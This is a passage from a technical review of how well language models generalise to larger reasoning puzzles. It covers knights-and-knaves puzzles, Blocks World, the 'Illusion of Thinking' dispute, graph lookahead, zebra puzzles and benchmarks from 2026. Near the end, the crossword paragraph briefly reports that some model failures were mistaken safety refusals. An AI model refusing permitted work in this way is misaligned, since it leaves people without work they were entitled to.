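| After training | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 91 | 73 | 77 | 78 | 75 | 88 | 83 |

Training on puzzles with up to seven people raised the model's accuracy on eight-person puzzles from 1% to 67%. Guessing would solve about 0.4% of these puzzles, so the original model was barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning on map routes brought no comparable gain. One difference is that the puzzle training included sizes that the model seldom solved at first.

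Still, a result with one extra person is weak evidence of length generalisation. The extrapolation factor is 8/7, or about 1.14, at a threshold of 65%. It is 1 at 80% and below 1 at 90%, because the model fell short of 90% even within its training range. The researchers did not test puzzles with more than eight people.

If the model made errors at a constant rate per person, its 91% accuracy at six people would imply 90% at seven, and its 80% at seven would imply 77% at eight. The actual scores were about 10 points lower both at seven, the largest size in training, and at eight, so accuracy did not suddenly collapse just beyond the training range. But if it kept falling at the same pace, it would drop below 50% by ten people. The original model may also have seen larger knights-and-knaves puzzles in its general training, since the genre is old.

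A later method did better on the same kind of puzzle but was not tested on larger ones. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used a solver during training to reward reasoning steps that were both valid and new. They trained and tested Qwen3-8B on puzzles with 2 to 8 people, and its score rose from 56% to 93%, compared with 77% when the reward depended mainly on the final answer.

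### Small transformers on larger puzzles

Training small models from scratch or from old, modest checkpoints gives more control over puzzle size. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* used four puzzles, with sizes 1 to 7 for training and 8 to 10 for testing. The model takes the current state and the goal as input, outputs the next state, then continues from that state alone, much as in the inductive scratchpad.

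The method worked on only one puzzle, Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. A pretrained T5 model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on the puzzle, solved 97% of new problems with up to 7 blocks. It solved 84% with either 8 or 9 blocks and 75% with 10, so the extrapolation factor is at least 1.4 at a threshold of 75%. GPT-2, with twice as many parameters, solved at most 25% within the training range and none beyond it.

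Solutions grew only moderately, from an average of about 6 moves at the training sizes to 9 at the larger ones. If errors were independent, T5 made roughly one bad move in 200 within the training range and one in 40 beyond it. The drop therefore reflects less reliable moves as well as longer solutions.

The paper attributes T5's advantage to its two-way attention, which lets tokens of the current state attend to those of the goal, whereas GPT-2's tokens cannot attend to the goal because it comes later in the text. Two-way attention also helped in Vompa and Tammet's deduction experiments. But T5 also has the relative positional encoding that did well in Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

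On the other three puzzles, the models failed almost completely even at the training sizes, so we can't use the results to judge length generalisation. There were only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to seven discs, and T5 solved one that needed a single move. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking a safety rule. No model solved any River Crossing puzzle, perhaps because checking a move involves everyone on both banks, whereas a move in Blocks World depends only on the top blocks.

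### Why falling accuracy does not reveal the training range

A plot of accuracy against puzzle size measures how quickly puzzles get harder for a model. As with GSM-Infinite, it cannot by itself show extrapolation, because it doesn't include the sizes the model trained on. Suppose a large reasoning model solves nearly every puzzle of size 6 and none of size 12. It may never have trained on puzzles above size 6, or it may have trained on size 12 and still fail because those puzzles take more steps or tokens than it can manage. A model that solves size 12 may have trained on size 20.

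Generating new puzzles prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the model may still have trained on other puzzles of the same size. New puzzles are also hard to generate for the Tower of Hanoi, because the standard version has only one starting position for each number of discs.

Size is not always a good measure of difficulty either. In the knights-and-knaves table, DeepSeek-R1 did worse with three people than with seven.

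### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

The best-known experiment of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all now outdated, on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Blocks World and a game of jumping checkers. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

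Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had confused failures of reasoning with limits on output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disc solution but not the 13-disc one. Some outputs ended early with a note that the full list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disc solution, several models did very well in a small number of trials. River Crossing had a more basic flaw, because the experiment marked models down for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

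In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Hanoi puzzles and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models had already failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the eight-disc Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached the output limit. They rejected the use of programs because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

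The position of that first wrong move also suggests that errors did not simply accumulate at a constant rate. A model that made one error in every 40 moves would complete the 31 moves for five discs less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect on five discs, so its moves must have become less reliable as the number of discs grew.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the output limit explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight discs, so the output limit did not fully explain the failures. Having two copies of the model solve the puzzle together made the results worse, and the copies often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

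On River Crossing, using only solvable puzzles changed the result completely. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take about 200 crossings. The hardest puzzles for Gemini had four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair returns, and these steps repeat. Partners are never separated, so the safety rule is never broken. The solution gets longer with more pairs, but the step stays the same, as in the step formats that worked for parity and addition. With a smaller boat, the solver has to search for a safe combination at each crossing.

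Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models did badly on River Crossing because larger examples are rare on the web. That could be true, but nobody can check it without access to the training data.

### Longer searches through graphs and proofs

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, avoided solutions that grow exponentially. In their Deep Reasoning Dataset, a model must either find a route through a graph or give the next step of a proof built from the same graph by turning each link into an if-then rule.

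The measure of difficulty was lookahead, the number of links a solver must search from the start before it is clear which first step leads to the goal. If one of two branches ends after five links, the solver may have to follow both that far before it can choose. If only one link leaves the start, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is. Lookahead therefore differs from depth, although problems with more lookahead also have more links and more text.

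The dataset covers lookaheads from 2 to 800. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on graphs at small lookaheads, but their accuracy dropped sharply at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, or at a smaller one when more branches left the start. On proofs, the drop came at around 16 to 32. With two branches, accuracy then levelled off near 50%, the same as choosing a branch at random.

The two reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, and they generally wrote less as the lookahead increased. The researchers read 20 of R1's attempts that wrongly concluded there was no route. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link it needed, and in the other 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start and then continued correctly along the wrong one. Accuracy also fell on long chains with no branches, but when the prompt listed the links in order, all the models were nearly perfect. Copying an ordered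 list is an easier task, but the contrast suggests that finding the next link was a large part of the difficulty, just as finding the right digits was in the addition problems.

Rameshkumar and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are still limited by the complexity of their training examples. As evidence, they measured real graphs and proofs and found that problems beyond the models' limits are uncommon. In one large knowledge graph, a lookahead of 100 falls at the 99th percentile. These measurements make the conclusion plausible, but they acknowledge that they had no access to the models' training data.

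A follow-up, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, October 2026), shows that changing the training schedule can raise these limits. (This is a different Huang from the one who ran the experiments with dials and shuffles.) The team trained Qwen3-0.6B to give the next proof step without a chain of thought. When the lookahead rose by 8 at each stage of training, the model reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When training used the full range from the start, accuracy levelled off at about 45%.

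The test problems stayed within the training range, so the 98% does not measure length generalisation. But the schedule depends on some transfer from each stage to the next, and when the lookahead rose by 64 at a time, training stalled at a lookahead of 128. Progress also slowed as the lookahead grew, and the researchers used this slowdown to estimate that a model with 410 million parameters would eventually stop improving at a lookahead of 51, and one with 2.8 billion at 235.

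### Puzzles with many constraints

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability, graph colouring and Sudoku. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain level of difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

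A model that follows the right algorithm can still get worse suddenly as puzzles grow, if the number of steps grows exponentially. For example, a model that gets one Tower of Hanoi move in a thousand wrong would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 discs but only 2% with 12. For such puzzles, a sudden drop is therefore not evidence of pattern matching, as Utsho and colleagues infer from their claim that a model with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually.

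Grid puzzles, also called zebra puzzles, have many constraints but short answers. Each puzzle has several houses, each with an owner, a pet, a car and so on, and clues such as "the cat lives directly left of the red car" determine who has what. With N houses and M properties, there are (N!)^M possible grids. An older collection, ZebraLogic, has puzzles with up to six houses and six properties, or about 10¹⁷ possible grids. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, November 2026) added 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten properties, or about 10⁴⁶ possible grids.

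They tested open models with up to 30 billion parameters, both alone and with an exact solver. With the solver, the model only translates each clue into a formal constraint, and the solver searches for the grid. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, the model can correct its translation. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Possible grids | Qwen3-30B alone | Qwen3-30B with solver | gpt-oss-20b alone | gpt-oss-20b with solver |
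|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10³ | 99 | 98 | 91 | 100 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 96 | 98 | 61 | 99 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 55 | 93 | 14 | 93 |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 7 | 89 | 0 | 34 |
| 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ | 1 | 52 | 0 | 94 |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 0 | 39 | 0 | 71 |

The last column rises from 34% to 94% as the puzzles get larger, probably because the output limit was 4,096 tokens for the older puzzles and 30,720 for the new ones. The low score in the fourth row is therefore probably due more to the limit than to the puzzles. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b alone scored zero in the last two rows because every attempt ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so those scores do not show how the model would do with a higher limit.

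The solver also separates the effects of depth and breadth. It does the search, so the model no longer has to reason at greater depth as puzzles grow, but the model still has to translate every clue correctly, and one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. On the new puzzles, where the token limit was the same, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 94% to 71% as the grids grew, so breadth alone can still cause errors.

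### Models from the second half of 2026

The limits of eight discs or a lookahead of 100 were found in models from 2025, and newer models can solve dense puzzles without tools. *Darmok* (2026) gave models whole championship cryptic crosswords, in which each answer must fit both its clue and the letters of the answers that cross it. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 got every answer right whenever they returned a complete solution. Their failures included timeouts, mistaken safety refusals and outputs cut short by a token limit. With a higher limit, nine further attempts at the three hardest puzzles all produced complete solutions, and 268 of the 270 answers were correct. These crosswords test vocabulary as well as reasoning, and their size does not vary systematically.

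Longer reasoning can also leave too few tokens for an answer. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests models on 69 problems that each require a mathematical construction, and scores the constructions' quality. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 72 at medium effort to 44 at high effort, where 32 of its responses reached the 128,000-token limit. GPT-6 Astra produced valid constructions for all 69 problems without tools, and access to code and the web raised its score from 92 to 143. The same tools raised Claude Opus 5.5's number of valid constructions from 57 to 69.

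Models can still do worse on larger puzzles when they have tools. *Codoku* (2026) gave five frontier models a coding agent and 300 puzzles about the behaviour of newly generated programs. Every model did worse on the large puzzles than on the small ones. The models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles and at most 54% of the large ones. The large programs also contain branches and nested loops, which the small ones lack, so the drop reflects a change in the kind of reasoning as well as its length.
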